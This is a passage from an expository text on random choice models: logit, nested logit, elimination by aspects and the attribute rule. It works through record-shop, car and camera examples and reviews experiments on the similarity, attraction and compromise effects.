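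Nested logit can treat the recordings as one nest. If a nest of one recording has a value of 1.05, a nest of n recordings has a value of 1.05 × n^μ, where μ is the nest parameter. With μ set to 0.067, nested logit matches elimination by aspects at two recordings. At ten recordings, nested logit gives Debussy a probability of .45, compared with .40 under elimination by aspects. At a hundred, the probabilities are .41 and .14.

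### Exact copies and the tie rule

If the Beethoven recordings have no private features, a buyer who selects "Beethoven" cannot eliminate any of them, and they tie. Kohli and Jedidi avoid ties by assuming that no two options have the same aspects. Tomlinson and Benson split the probability equally among tied options, so Debussy's probability stays at 1/2 however many Beethoven recordings the shop stocks, and each of n Beethoven recordings gets 1/(2n). Logit gives Debussy 1/(1 + n), which is .33 with two Beethoven recordings and .09 with ten.

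Under elimination by aspects, the result for Debussy holds for exact copies in general, provided that the tie rule always picks one of the tied options. An exact copy passes and fails the same tests as its original, so for any fixed order of aspects, adding the copy can't change whether some other option wins. A buyer who takes the first copy on the shelf satisfies the condition on ties. But a buyer who reacts to a tie by starting the whole process again would keep going until they selected Debussy. Adding a second copy of the other option would then raise Debussy's probability from 1/2 to 1, which violates regularity.

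The equal split between copies is a separate assumption. Shrinking the private features of near-duplicates to nothing determines Debussy's share, but not how the two recordings divide the rest. Kohli and Jedidi keep the private weights equal as they shrink, so the recordings end up with equal shares. If one weight instead stays three times as large as the other while both shrink, the recordings' shares stay in a ratio of three to one.

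Private features can matter together even when each one is tiny. If ten thousand Beethoven recordings each have a private weight of 0.0001, these weights add up to the weight of "Beethoven", and Debussy's share falls to a third.

A defender of logit could merge exact copies into one option before applying the rule. That gives the right answer for exact copies, but it requires a threshold for how different two recordings must be to count as separate options. With ten recordings, Debussy's share drops from .50 to .09 as soon as the differences cross that threshold. For a fixed number of recordings, elimination by aspects has no such jump. Nested logit has no jump either, but it doesn't treat exact copies as a special case, so they still reduce Debussy's share. At μ = 0.067, that share is .49 with two exact copies and .46 with ten. The loss disappears only in the limit as μ goes to zero.

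### A copy with one small improvement

Suppose the shop has a plain Beethoven recording and an otherwise identical one with a booklet, whose weight is 0.05. Under elimination by aspects, nobody buys the plain recording while the other is in stock, just as nobody takes the plain trip to Paris when the same trip comes with a dollar. The recording with the booklet gets a share of 0.51, the Debussy gets 0.49 and the plain recording gets nothing. The shares would be the same if the shop didn't stock the plain recording, because an option that has no advantage over one of its rivals can't win or affect the other options' shares.

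Under logit, a buyer choosing between the plain record and the same record with a booklet picks the plain one with probability .49. When the Debussy is also on sale, the probabilities are .33 for the plain record, .33 for the Debussy and .34 for the record with the booklet. Adding the plain record, which nobody has a reason to buy, therefore reduces the Debussy's share by about a third, from .49 to .33.

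Nested logit falls between the two. At μ = 0.067, a buyer choosing between the recordings picks the plain one a third of the time. Getting this below 1 percent requires a μ of about 0.011, but a value that low makes other choices within the nest too predictable. For example, two recordings by different conductors might have private features that weigh 0.30 and 0.35. The difference is again 0.05, but now each record has something the other lacks. Elimination by aspects gives the better one a probability of .54, compared with 1 for the record with the booklet. He and Natenzon point out that in nested logit, the nest parameter serves as the distance between any two members of a nest. The two probabilities are therefore similar when μ = 0.067, at .64 for the better conductor's recording and .67 for the record with the booklet. No single value of μ can make the choice of the booklet nearly certain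 and keep the choice between conductors close to even.

### A record that overlaps with two others

Suppose one record has Beethoven on one side and Debussy on the other. The other options are an all-Beethoven record and an all-Debussy record, which share no aspects with each other. Let each composer have a weight of 1, and let each single-composer record also have a private aspect of weight 1, such as a second work. Every record then has a total weight of 2, and in every pair the two records are equally likely to be chosen.

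With all three on sale, there are four useful tests of equal weight. The mixed record can't win on the first test, because it has no aspect of its own. It has to survive a test on one composer and then beat the remaining record on the other:

P(mixed) = 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/4

Under elimination by aspects, each single-composer record is chosen immediately with probability 1/4 and after a composer test with probability 1/8, for a total of 3/8. The mixed record is chosen with probability 1/4, less often than either rival, because it loses some of its buyers to each of them. This is the lowest probability that the multiplicative inequality allows for a record chosen half the time against each rival alone. Logit gives each of the three records a probability of 1/3.

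No preference tree can reproduce these figures. If the tree groups the mixed record with one rival, say the all-Beethoven record, those two must split their buyers equally, as they would in a pair. With a shared weight of 1, each gets .30 and the all-Debussy record gets .40. If the tree instead groups the two single-composer records, the mixed record gets the largest share. Nested logit has the same limitation because it also fixes the ratio of choice probabilities for two members of a nest.

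### The attribute rule

Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, propose a close relative of elimination by aspects called the attribute rule. The person draws one attribute, with probability proportional to its value, from all the attributes present on the menu. They then choose among the options that have it, with probability proportional to how strongly each option has it. Write w(x) for the value of attribute x and η(s, x) for its intensity in option s, a whole number that is zero if s lacks it. Then

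P(s, A) = the sum over attributes x of [w(x) / the total value of the attributes present in A] × [η(s, x) / the total intensity of x in A]

If no two options share an attribute, the attribute rule is the same as the logit rule. Otherwise, it differs from elimination by aspects after the first draw. Tversky's procedure narrows the remaining options using another aspect that separates them, while the attribute rule chooses among them by a second lottery.

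When the aspect weights are used as values and every intensity is 1, the attribute rule gives the Debussy the same shares as elimination by aspects, .48 with two recordings and .40 with ten. The two rules also make the same prediction for the mixed record. The attribute rule needs no separate tie rule for exact copies, because their equal intensities already split the choice equally.

The two models disagree about the booklet. Let a be the weight of what only x has, b the weight of what only y has and c the weight of what they share. With all intensities equal to 1, the attribute rule gives

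P(x, y) = (a + c/2)/(a + b + c) = 1/2 + (a − b)/[2(a + b + c)]

Restle's rule has the same form but divides by a + b only. The attribute rule also includes the shared weight in the denominator, which moves the probabilities for every pair towards 1/2, so a buyer picks the plain record over the one with the booklet with probability .48. A modeller can avoid this near-even split by representing the improvement as an intensity. If the better record has "Beethoven" at intensity 99, the plain one has it at 1, and there are no other attributes, the buyer picks the plain one over the better one 1 percent of the time, and the probability of choosing Debussy remains 1/2.

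Gul and colleagues define duplicates by behaviour. Two options are duplicates for a person if swapping one for the other never changes the probability of choosing anything else. For someone who cares mainly about colour, two buses that differ only in colour may not be duplicates. A set of options can also be a duplicate of a single option. Their main theorem assumes a very wide variety of options. Under that assumption, the attribute rule is the only rule that meets two conditions: duplicates count as one option, and the rest of the menu doesn't affect which of two sets people choose from more often, as long as it shares no attributes with those sets. One can also infer the attributes and their values from choices, up to a common scale. The assumption requires each attribute to have several options with that attribute and no other. In an ordinary shop, different lists of attributes could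 fit the same sales.

The attribute rule protects an option's share against duplicates only if the option has no attributes in common with the copied one. Suppose every record in the shop has a common attribute of weight 1, such as being on vinyl. Elimination by aspects ignores this attribute. Under the attribute rule, a buyer who draws "vinyl" picks at random from the whole shelf, where ten exact copies of the Beethoven take up ten of the eleven places. Debussy's share falls from 1/2 with one copy to .36 with ten. A modeller who uses this rule therefore has to decide whether to list features that every option has.

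The rule also allows patterns that elimination by aspects forbids. In an example from Gul and colleagues, one airline flies to two destinations, a second flies only to the first and a third only to the second. A traveller likes both destinations equally and doesn't care about airlines. They choose the first airline over either of the others with probability 3/4, because they always choose it if they draw the destination its rival lacks and choose it half the time if they draw the other. With all three on offer, they choose it half the time whichever destination they draw. Its probability is therefore 1/2, which is below the minimum of 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 required by the multiplicative inequality. If the two destinations were the only aspects in Tversky's model, the traveller would always choose the first airline, because it has every aspect that either rival has.

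Unequal intensities can even produce cycles. Gul and colleagues construct an example with three options and three equally valued attributes. Each pair of options shares one attribute, which one option has at intensity 4 and the other at intensity 1. The first option beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 3/5. Gul and colleagues also prove that an attribute rule can approximate any random utility model arbitrarily closely, including every version of elimination by aspects. A good fit alone is therefore little evidence for an attribute rule, as with cross-nested logit.

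Copies can also appear in later menus. Gul and colleagues extend the rule to choices made in stages by treating the possible final outcomes as attributes. Suppose someone can take one option now or open a second menu with three others, and all four options have equal value. Under the extended rule, they take the first option with probability 1/4, and adding another menu that repeats two of the three later options doesn't change that probability. A logit rule that valued each menu at the sum of its contents would lower it to 1/6.

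More strangely, removing one of several chances to choose an option can make a person more likely to choose it. A traveller who likes trains and buses equally, and can book either for today, tomorrow or the day after, takes the train half the time. If there is no train on the last day, the probability of taking the train rises to 13/24, or .54. With fewer trains to come, a traveller thinking of trains is more likely to book one today, while one thinking of buses waits as often as before and may change their mind.

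### Which predictions separate the models

The table shows the results with all intensities in the attribute rule set to 1. Nested logit uses μ = 0.067 in the rows about recordings and copies. For the mixed record, it uses μ = 0.585, which matches the tree.

| Case | Logit | Nested logit | Elimination by aspects | Attribute rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debussy, with one recording | .49 | .49 | .49 | .49 |
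| Debussy, with two recordings | .32 | .48 | .48 | .48 |
| Debussy, with ten recordings | .09 | .45 | .40 | .40 |
| Debussy, with two exact copies | .33 | .49 | .50 | .50 |
| Debussy, with ten exact copies | .09 | .46 | .50 | .50 |
| The same, if all records share a feature of weight 1 | .09 | .46 | .50 | .36 |
| Plain record, against one with a booklet | .49 | .33 | 0 | .48 |
| Mixed record, against two single-composer records | .33 | .30 | .25 | .25 |
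| Airline with both destinations, among three | .60 | at least .56 | at least .56 | .50 |

An experiment that adds one near-duplicate can distinguish logit from the other three models. About 60 independent choices would distinguish a share of .32 from one of .48 at conventional error rates (5 percent false alarms and 20 percent misses). The same experiment can't distinguish the other three models from each other, however many people take part.

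A researcher needs menus of at least two sizes to tell nested logit from elimination by aspects, because some value of μ will always match the results at one size. If the result for two recordings fixes μ, distinguishing .45 from .40 at ten recordings would take a little over 600 choices. The gap is much larger for the booklet, but because people sometimes make mistakes, a researcher would have to vary the size of the improvement, as with the Paris bonus.

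Adding similar recordings never separates elimination by aspects from the attribute rule if the recordings' private features are equal and the Debussy shares nothing with them. Unequal private features can separate the models. If they weigh 0.15 and 0.05, elimination by aspects gives the stronger recording a probability of .75 in a pair, and the attribute rule gives it .54. However, the attribute rule would also give .75 if the recordings had intensities of 3 and 1 on "Beethoven". The airline pattern avoids this problem because, when the pair probabilities are 3/4, elimination by aspects can't predict a probability below 9/16 with any aspects or weights, and neither can nested logit with any nest parameter between 0 and 1. The test works only on one person's choices, not on a group's.

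## What experiments on similar options found

Debreu's objection to the logit rule was a thought experiment about records. In 1963 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak turned it into a real experiment, using very similar gambles instead of records. According to *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, by Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues, Tversky later cited the 1963 results as evidence against simple scalability.

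Tversky also cited his 1969 experiment with Russo, in which prison inmates picked the larger of two rectangles more often when the two had similar shapes. The question was about area, so the inmates had no reason to prefer one shape to another. Similarity seems to have made the areas easier to compare.

### Politicians, athletes and film stars

In 1971 David Rumelhart and James Greeno tested the logit rule against Restle's on matters of taste. They showed 234 people all 36 pairs of nine celebrities and asked which person in each pair they would rather spend an hour talking to. The celebrities were three politicians (Lyndon Johnson, Harold Wilson and Charles de Gaulle), three athletes (Johnny Unitas, Carl Yastrzemski and A. J. Foyt) and three film stars (Brigitte Bardot, Elizabeth Taylor and Sophia Loren).

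The logit rule predicts the choices in all 36 pairs from nine values. Restle's rule also allows people in the same profession to share aspects, which cancel when those people are compared with each other. It therefore predicts more lopsided choices within a profession than the logit rule does. The table compares some of the observed choices with the predictions of a logit rule fitted to all the pairs.

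| Choice | Observed | Fitted logit |
|---|---|---|
| Unitas over Yastrzemski | 75% | 62% |
| Loren over Bardot | 79% | 72% |
| Johnson over Wilson | 68% | 62% |
| Unitas over Johnson | 25% | 24% |
| Yastrzemski over Johnson | 22% | 16% |

People chose Unitas and Yastrzemski over Johnson almost equally often, but three quarters preferred Unitas when choosing between the two athletes. In eight of the nine pairs within a profession, the choices were more lopsided than the fitted logit rule predicts. The exception was Unitas against Foyt, where the choices split almost evenly.

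Rumelhart and Greeno rejected the logit rule and found that Restle's rule fitted acceptably. In 1979, Tversky and Sattath reanalysed the data with a preference tree that had one shared link for each profession. Using three more weights than logit, the tree reduced the chi-square statistic, which measures misfit, from 78.2 to 30.0. The expected values, if each model were correct, are about 28 for logit and 25 for the tree. Tversky and Sattath also fitted trees to choices among political parties and among academic disciplines.

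These percentages come from a group of people who each saw each pair once. Carroll and De Soete, in *Toward a New Paradigm for the Study of Multiattribute Choice Behavior*, explain that researchers often settle for such data because people remember what they said about a well-known name and tend to repeat it, so asking them again doesn't give an independent answer. Researchers then treat answers from different people as if they were repeated answers from one person, which can be misleading.

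### Dots, gambles and college applicants

Tversky's 1972 experiment avoided this problem by having the same people choose repeatedly. The three tasks were judging which pattern had the most dots, choosing among gambles, and picking the most promising college applicant. Exploring Economics' *the quirks of human decisions* describes the dots as an easy visual task with a single metric, whereas the gambles and applicants differed on several criteria. In each task, two of the three options were similar and the third was different.

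The test used choices between pairs to predict choices from all three options. Suppose x and y are similar gambles and z is a different one. Someone picks x over z 60 percent of the time, y over z 50 percent, and x over y 75 percent. Fitting a logit rule to the two pairs that include z gives values of 1.5 for x and 1 each for y and z. For elimination by aspects, assume z shares no aspects with x or y. The three pairs then give weights of .75 for what only x has, .25 for what only y has, .75 for what x and y share, and 1 for z.

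| Option | Logit | Elimination by aspects |
|---|---|---|
| x | .43 | .48 |
| y | .29 | .16 |
| z | .29 | .36 |

This example also shows how to test order independence. People choose y and z equally often when offered only those two, so every simply scalable model predicts that they will also choose them equally often from the full menu, but elimination by aspects predicts that they will choose z more than twice as often as y.

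Tversky found that the logit rule predicted choices among three dot patterns well. It failed for the gambles and the applicants, because people chose the dissimilar option more often than it predicted. If two options are nearly tied when offered as a pair, this shift can reverse their order when a third is added, which no simply scalable model allows.

This is probably because the randomness had different sources. Someone who estimates the number of dots in three patterns makes a largely independent error for each. Someone choosing between gambles varies in how much they care about the size of the prize compared with the chance of winning it. When the prize matters more to them, both of the gambles with large prizes become more attractive.

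However, similarity did affect choices between the rectangles, which was a perceptual task, so the difference is not simply between perception and preference. *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood, Brown and colleagues, 2013) also found a similarity effect when people judged which rectangle was largest. People can compare rectangles by both height and width, whereas with Tversky's dots they had only a number to estimate.

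Elimination by aspects can account for the higher share of the dissimilar option, but the data did not test the model very severely. The model includes the logit rule as a special case, so with freely chosen weights it can never fit worse than that rule. Its predictions from pairwise choices also depend on small differences in the percentages. In the example, if the person picked x over y 60 percent of the time instead of 75, the estimated overlap would be zero and the two models would agree. With twenty choices per pair, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. If all three pairs are ties, the overlap can't be estimated from them, and under elimination by aspects z's share could be anything between a third and a half.

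### Several effects under one name

Under Tversky's similarity hypothesis, if x and y are similar, adding y to a menu of x and z should lower x's share relative to z, and adding x to a menu of y and z should lower y's share relative to z. Davis-Stober and colleagues call this a two-sided effect and point out that much of Tversky's evidence better supports a one-sided effect, in which only one of the predictions holds.

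A one-sided effect can be consistent with elimination by aspects. The model predicts a strictly one-sided effect when one of the similar options has every aspect of the other. In the booklet example, the better Beethoven recording takes all the plain one's buyers and loses none. If the weaker option has only a small advantage of its own, the model predicts two effects, but one may be too small to detect.

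Experimenters also measure the effect in different ways. Tversky compared choices from pairs with choices from a menu of three. Others compare two menus of three that share two options, for example one with x, z and a near-copy of x, and another with x, z and a near-copy of z. If x does worse relative to z on the first menu than on the second, the experiment can't show whether the copy of x hurt x, the copy of z hurt z, or both. Davis-Stober and colleagues argue that without such distinctions, claims that a model "captures" the similarity effect are hopelessly vague.

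Attempts to reproduce the similarity effect and other effects of the menu have had mixed results, and some have found the opposite of the usual effect. In a 2021 review summarised by Davis-Stober and colleagues, Spektor and colleagues identify three factors that matter: how the options are arranged on the screen, how concrete they are, and how much time people have. Numerical attributes such as sums of money tend to produce clearer effects than abstract shapes. In *Where are the context effects?* (2023), Cai and Pleskac add that the effects depend on where the options' attribute values lie relative to one another, and that nearly all earlier studies used one particular arrangement of those values. In *Mapping Context Effects Across Preference, Perception, And Belief-based Judgments* (2025), they ask whether the effects reliably appear when the options come from the whole range of attribute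 values.

### Testing one person on every menu

Elimination by aspects is a random utility model, so evidence against random utility in a person's choices is also evidence against elimination by aspects. A proper test requires choices from every menu. McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues (2020) ran such a test with 141 people and five lotteries in *Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly*. The lotteries came from Tversky's 1969 study of preference cycles, with prizes updated to 2014 dollars, so the choices should have been difficult for any model with consistent rankings to explain. Each person chose six times from each of the 26 menus, and the experimenters played one of their chosen lotteries for real money.

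Four people's choices gave strong evidence against random utility, with odds of more than 50 to 1. For 115 of the 141 participants, the evidence favoured random utility, but it was usually too weak to matter much. This is partly because the method limits how strong the evidence in favour can be. McCausland and colleagues explain that the support for a hypothesis can't exceed the reciprocal of its prior probability, which here meant odds of about 17 to 1 for any one person. Taken together, the data suggest that between 80 and 96 percent of people satisfy random utility.

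Most people therefore pass this test, but people who follow the logit rule or the nested logit would pass it too. The data also hardly distinguish random utility from regularity, its best-known consequence. The experiment included extra menus where one lottery had both the highest prize and the highest chance of winning. On those menus, 100 people never missed the best lottery, and another 25 missed it only once in eleven opportunities. Elimination by aspects predicts no such mistakes, but most people made them rarely or never.

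The multiplicative inequality sets a minimum for the probability of choosing an option from a combined menu, so it is a more specific test of elimination. In *Bayesian inference and model comparison for random choice structures*, McCausland and Marley (2014) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 18 people chose 20 times between each pair of five lotteries. They found very strong evidence against the inequality for seven of the 18, and concluded that elimination by aspects fails for a large fraction of participants.

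That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment contained only pairs, and McCausland and Marley later proved that choices between pairs cannot violate the inequality. The 2014 result depends on their prior assumptions about how people would choose from larger menus. If someone picks x over y, y over z and x over z 95 percent of the time each, the inequality requires them to choose x from all three at least 90 percent of the time. The minimum shares of the three options add up to 95 percent, which leaves only 5 percent to vary, so most guesses about the missing choices will violate the inequality. Five of the seven people were in fact among the six most consistent choosers.

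The 2020 experiment is better suited to this question because it includes the larger menus. McCausland and Marley report that its evidence on the inequality varied greatly from person to person, so some people may choose by elimination while others don't.

### Thirty-two kinds of choice

McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober (2024), in *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice*, tested the same conditions on a population. They surveyed 1,042 Canadian adults about 32 topics, from pizzas and paintings to flights and marijuana policy. Each person saw only one menu per topic, drawn from five options, so no answer could be affected by an earlier choice among the same options. About 40 people saw each menu.

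Regularity and random utility held up well across the 32 choice topics together, although the evidence from any single topic was weak. Evidence on the multiplicative inequality varied much more. It was moderately in favour for some topics but very strongly against for three, which were judging which of several cities is furthest north, dividing a trip between flying time and waiting time, and choosing between a smaller payment now and a larger one later.

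The options in all three subjects have a natural order, and McCausland and Marley had argued that the inequality should fail for such options. The flights are an especially clear case, because the five trips lie on a straight line when flying time is plotted against waiting time. Anyone who weighs the two kinds of time in a fixed ratio will prefer one end of the line, and so will never choose the middle of three trips. But the middle trip can still be chosen often when it is paired with either of the others, if some people hate waiting and others hate flying. The straight line can't be the whole explanation, because the five hotel rooms also lie almost on a line when price is plotted against rating, and the evidence against the inequality was weaker for them.

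When people chose how to divide a donation of 100 dollars, their choices gave very strong evidence against strong stochastic transitivity, which the logit rule implies. Two of the options gave 35 dollars to arthritis research and 60 to a cancer society, and differed only in whether the last 5 dollars went to a firearm rights group or a gun control group. Under Restle's rule, the shared 95 dollars would cancel, and the choice between these two options would depend entirely on the gun groups. In comparisons with the other options, the same 5 dollars would matter much less. That could produce the kind of violation the experimenters found. The data were roughly neutral on moderate stochastic transitivity, which Restle's rule does imply.

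The survey also included options whose overlap is easy to see, such as films described only by their two stars. A film with Tom Hanks and Scarlett Johansson shares Hanks with a film starring him and Brad Pitt, and Johansson with a film starring her and Angelina Jolie. If each star is an aspect of equal weight, these films have the same structure as the mixed record and its two single-composer rivals. Elimination by aspects predicts that people choosing among the three will pick the Hanks and Johansson film a quarter of the time, whereas the logit rule predicts a third. McCausland and colleagues have left the analysis of similarity effects in these data for later work.

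### What pooling can mimic

In pooled data, a similarity effect can appear even if no individual shows one. Suppose half of a shop's customers rank the Debussy first, a quarter rank one Beethoven recording first and a quarter the other, and all the Beethoven fans rank the Debussy last. The Debussy gets half the sales against either Beethoven recording alone, and still gets half when all three are in stock. This is the pattern Debreu expected, but here every customer follows a fixed ranking instead of choosing at random.

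Customers who follow the logit rule exactly can produce a similar pattern. For example, half of them might give the Debussy a value of 9 and each Beethoven recording a value of 1, while the other half have the opposite values.

| Customers | Debussy's share against one Beethoven | Debussy's share against two |
|---|---|---|
| Debussy fans | .90 | .82 |
| Beethoven fans | .10 | .05 |
| Everyone | .50 | .44 |

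A logit rule fitted to the whole group's pair choices would predict a share of .33 for the Debussy when both Beethovens are on sale. The observed share is .44 because customers have different tastes, and those who like one Beethoven recording tend to like the other. This difference could be mistaken for evidence of shared aspects, even though IIA holds for each customer.

Davis-Stober and colleagues point out that pooling people's choices can also hide an effect that every individual shows. Suppose y resembles x. One person picks x over z 90 percent of the time when y is unavailable. When y is added, that person picks x 80 percent of the time, y 10 percent and z 10 percent. A second person picks x over z only 10 percent of the time, and when y is added picks x 2 percent of the time, y 78 percent and z 20 percent. For both people, adding y slightly lowers x's share of the choices that go to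 x or z. But when their choices are combined, that share rises from 50 to 73 percent, because the second person now mostly picks y and so contributes few choices of x or z.

Even one person's choices can reflect a mix of preferences if their tastes change during the experiment. In the 2020 experiment, one participant switched exactly once in each of the ten pairs, choosing one lottery for the first few trials and the other from then on. Someone who saw only the totals would think this person was choosing at random. McCausland and colleagues found few people who clearly behaved this way, and they point out that if a person follows different random utility models at different times, the totals still satisfy random utility. Order independence, however, can hold at each time and still fail for the totals.

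The celebrity data therefore show that the logit rule fails for the group, but they do not show that any one participant ignored what two athletes had in common. Tversky's data on repeated choices by individuals are better evidence for his theory, although they cover a much smaller range of options.

### Do people eliminate options?

People could produce all the choice patterns described so far without eliminating anything. Carroll and De Soete describe an alternative, the wandering vector model, in which a person gives each attribute a weight, adds up the weighted attributes of each option and picks the option with the highest total. The weights vary at random from one choice to the next. When the weight on prize money rises, all the gambles with large prizes gain together, so similar options compete mainly with each other. Carroll and De Soete apply this family of models to Rumelhart and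 Greeno's celebrity data, which Tversky and Sattath also fitted with a tree.

How people look up information gives more direct evidence. In 1976 John Payne asked people to think aloud while choosing an apartment from a board that hid each fact until they asked for it. With two apartments, people tended to look up the same facts about both. With six or twelve, they often dropped an apartment after one or two facts and examined the rest more closely. This pattern is consistent with elimination, at least on long menus. It doesn't show that people pick aspects at random in proportion to their weights, because a person who always started with rent would search in much the same way. The results also suggest that elimination may be least common on menus of two or three options, which most tests of the model use.

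A 2018 study by Cataldo and Cohen, cited by Davis-Stober and colleagues, found that the strength and even the direction of some effects depended on whether the table encouraged people to compare options one attribute at a time or to read about one option at a time. Elimination by aspects assumes that people always compare options one attribute at a time. If the layout can change how people search, the model may describe choices from some displays better than others.

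Evidence about time pressure is harder to reconcile with the model. Under elimination by aspects, the first test decides whether the buyer takes the Debussy. If a shop assistant interrupted after that test and the buyer had to pick at random from what was left, the Debussy's share would be the same. Time pressure should therefore not change this part of the similarity effect. Davis-Stober and colleagues report that effects of the menu are generally stronger when people have more time, but that generalisation includes effects unrelated to elimination.

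Elimination also predicts that people will choose the dissimilar option faster on average. A buyer who chooses the Debussy needs only one test, while a buyer who chooses a Beethoven recording often needs two, one to rule out the Debussy and one to decide between the recordings. This difference would remain even if people set aside shared features before they start, as Shubatt and Yang's response-time data suggest they do for pairs, because "Beethoven" is not shared by all three records.

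Choices alone can distinguish elimination by aspects from the wandering vector model when three options lie on a straight line, like the flights, and one person is equally likely to prefer either end. Under the wandering vector model, this person chooses like Corbin and Marley's researcher and never picks the middle option from all three, because a weighted total is always highest at one end of a line. Under elimination by aspects, the person picks the middle option at least a quarter of the time. The population survey can't distinguish the models, because a mix of people with fixed weights would also avoid the middle. An experimenter would need the same person to choose repeatedly from the pairs and from all three options.

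## Context effects that shared features cannot explain

In the similarity effect, a new option makes people less likely to choose the options it resembles. But if the new option is clearly worse than a similar existing one, people may choose the existing one more often than before. This is called the attraction effect, or asymmetric dominance, and the worse option is called a decoy. In the compromise effect, people choose an option more often because a new rival puts it in the middle of the range. Elimination by aspects has difficulty explaining both the attraction and compromise effects, and the attraction effect directly contradicts it.

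### A decoy that almost nobody chooses

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave 153 business students choices among cars, beers, restaurants, lotteries, film and televisions, each described by two attributes. Car A scored 100 for ride quality and did 27 miles per gallon, while car B scored 80 and did 33. When these were the only two options, 44 percent chose A. When there was also a third car, which rode as well as A but did only 24 miles per gallon, 66 percent chose A. The third car had no advantage over A, but it had a smoother ride than B.

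The favoured option's share rose in 18 of the 24 comparisons. The average gain over all 24 was 9 points, even though students picked the decoys only about 2 percent of the time. Decoys that were worse on the favoured option's weak attribute, like the car that used more fuel, added 13 points, compared with only 4 for decoys that were worse on its strong attribute.

The effect was much smaller within individuals. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys, and the favoured options' share was 53 percent, compared with 56 percent with them. Huber and colleagues thought many students had repeated their earlier choices.

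### Why random utility models cannot allow it

Luce remarked in 1977 that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not refuted. The attraction effect violates it. Suppose 100 buyers each have a ranking of the three cars, and 44 of them rank A above B. If adding the decoy doesn't change the rankings, some of the 44 might switch to it, but the other 56 still prefer B to A and so won't choose A. A's share can therefore only stay the same or fall. For it to reach 66, at least 22 buyers must reverse their ranking of A and B because the decoy was added.

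Every random utility model treats choice probabilities as the shares of such rankings, so none of them allows the effect. This includes the logit rule and elimination by aspects, in which each state of mind gives a ranking, as well as models in which tastes differ between people. Comparing separate groups is a fair test because an option's share in a group can rise only if some of its members violate regularity.

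Under elimination by aspects, a dominated decoy should change nothing, just as stocking the plain Beethoven recording beside the one with a booklet changed nothing. Give "smooth ride" a weight of 11, "over 30 miles per gallon" 14 and "over 25 miles per gallon" 5. With only A and B on the menu, both pass the last test, so A wins with probability 11/25 = .44. With the decoy present, A can win in two ways:

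- The buyer selects "smooth ride" first (11/30), which drops B, and A then beats the decoy for certain.
- The buyer selects "over 25" first (5/30), which drops the decoy, and A then beats B with probability 11/25.

The total is 11/30 + 5/30 × 11/25 = .44, as before. Logit predicts that it would fall, because the decoy takes some share from both cars.

Violating regularity can be sensible. Huber and colleagues repeat Corbin and Marley's example of a diner who never orders the most expensive dish. Adding a more expensive dish makes the previously most expensive one acceptable. The diner cares how a dish's price ranks on the menu, which no list of the dish's own features can express.

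### The pull of the middle

Tversky later collected evidence against his own model. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Simonson and Tversky ran 22 experiments that compared groups who saw different menus. In one, 43 percent chose a Panasonic microwave oven at 35 percent off over a smaller Emerson with the same discount. When the menu also had a larger Panasonic at only 10 percent off, 60 percent chose the first Panasonic. Both groups had already looked through all the ovens, so the second group already knew about the larger Panasonic before seeing it on their menu.

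Their best-known result concerns Minolta cameras.

| Camera | Share of two | Share of three |
|---|---|---|
| $169.99 | 50% | 22% |
| $239.99 | 50% | 57% |
| $469.99 | not offered | 21% |

The most expensive camera took all its buyers from the cheapest one, although it was closer to the middle one in quality and price. With about 110 people in each group, the middle camera's rise from 50 to 57 percent is too small to establish a violation of regularity. But the ratio between the two cheaper cameras' shares changed greatly, which violates IIA. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* notes that every violation of regularity also violates IIA, but the reverse is not true.

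Price and quality thresholds give elimination by aspects the wrong prediction. Let a be the weight of the price thresholds that only the cheap camera meets, and b the weight of those that the cheap and middle cameras both meet. Let c be the weight of the quality thresholds that the middle and expensive cameras meet, and d the weight of those that only the expensive one meets. The tie between the two cheaper cameras means that a = c. If K is the total weight, then

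P(cheap) = (a + b/2)/K

P(middle) = (b/2 + a × b/(b + d))/K

The fraction b/(b + d) is at most 1, so the middle camera can never do better than the cheap one. Rieskamp and colleagues conclude that elimination by aspects fails to predict compromise effects. The model could predict them if the cheapest and most expensive cameras shared an aspect that the middle one lacked, but it is hard to think of such an aspect other than being at an end of the range.

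Extreme options can have this effect even when nobody can buy them. Simonson asked people to choose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours and one that lasted 14 hours but was more likely to corrode. The 12-hour battery was chosen by 57 percent of people. Its share was 66 percent when the list also showed an unavailable 10-hour battery, and 40 percent when it showed an unavailable 16-hour one.

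Simonson and Tversky explain the compromise effect by loss aversion, the tendency to give disadvantages more weight than equal advantages. The middle option has only small disadvantages compared with either extreme. Often only one extreme loses many buyers, usually the cheap one. When the choice was between an Emerson cassette player and a top Sony, 51 percent of buyers chose the Emerson and 49 percent the Sony. When a mid-priced Sony was added, the Emerson's share fell to 9 percent and the top Sony's to 43 percent.

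Earlier menus also affect choice. People chose between gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or music. When a coupon had cost 5 dollars in earlier choices, 73 percent later took the gifts with more cash, compared with 47 percent when it had cost 15 dollars. Both groups chose from the same later menus, so no model that depends only on the current menu can explain the difference.

### Numbers, pictures and tastes

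The attraction effect may depend on how experimenters describe the options. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) reported 19 studies in which people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one attribute without numbers. None produced the effect. In one, adding half-strength grape Kool-Aid to a choice between cherry and grape lowered the share of people who chose normal grape from 53 to 39 percent. The researchers also failed to replicate earlier findings with realistic materials, including two by Simonson and Tversky and the result for rectangles in *Not Just for Consumers*.

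Their most useful experiments kept the options the same and changed only the description.

| Favoured option | Description | Share without decoy | Share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky gamble (507 people) | Probabilities as numbers | 14% | 28% |
| Risky gamble (507 people) | Probabilities as a shaded wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Mid-priced television (240 people) | Picture quality as a rating | 33% | 57% |
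| Mid-priced television (240 people) | Picture quality as a photo | 53% | 35% |

A web survey of 4,033 people did not find the fall shown in the last row, though it did confirm the attraction effect for numerical ratings. If the fall were reliable, it would be another problem for elimination by aspects, because few people chose the decoy and so the rival television must have gained share.

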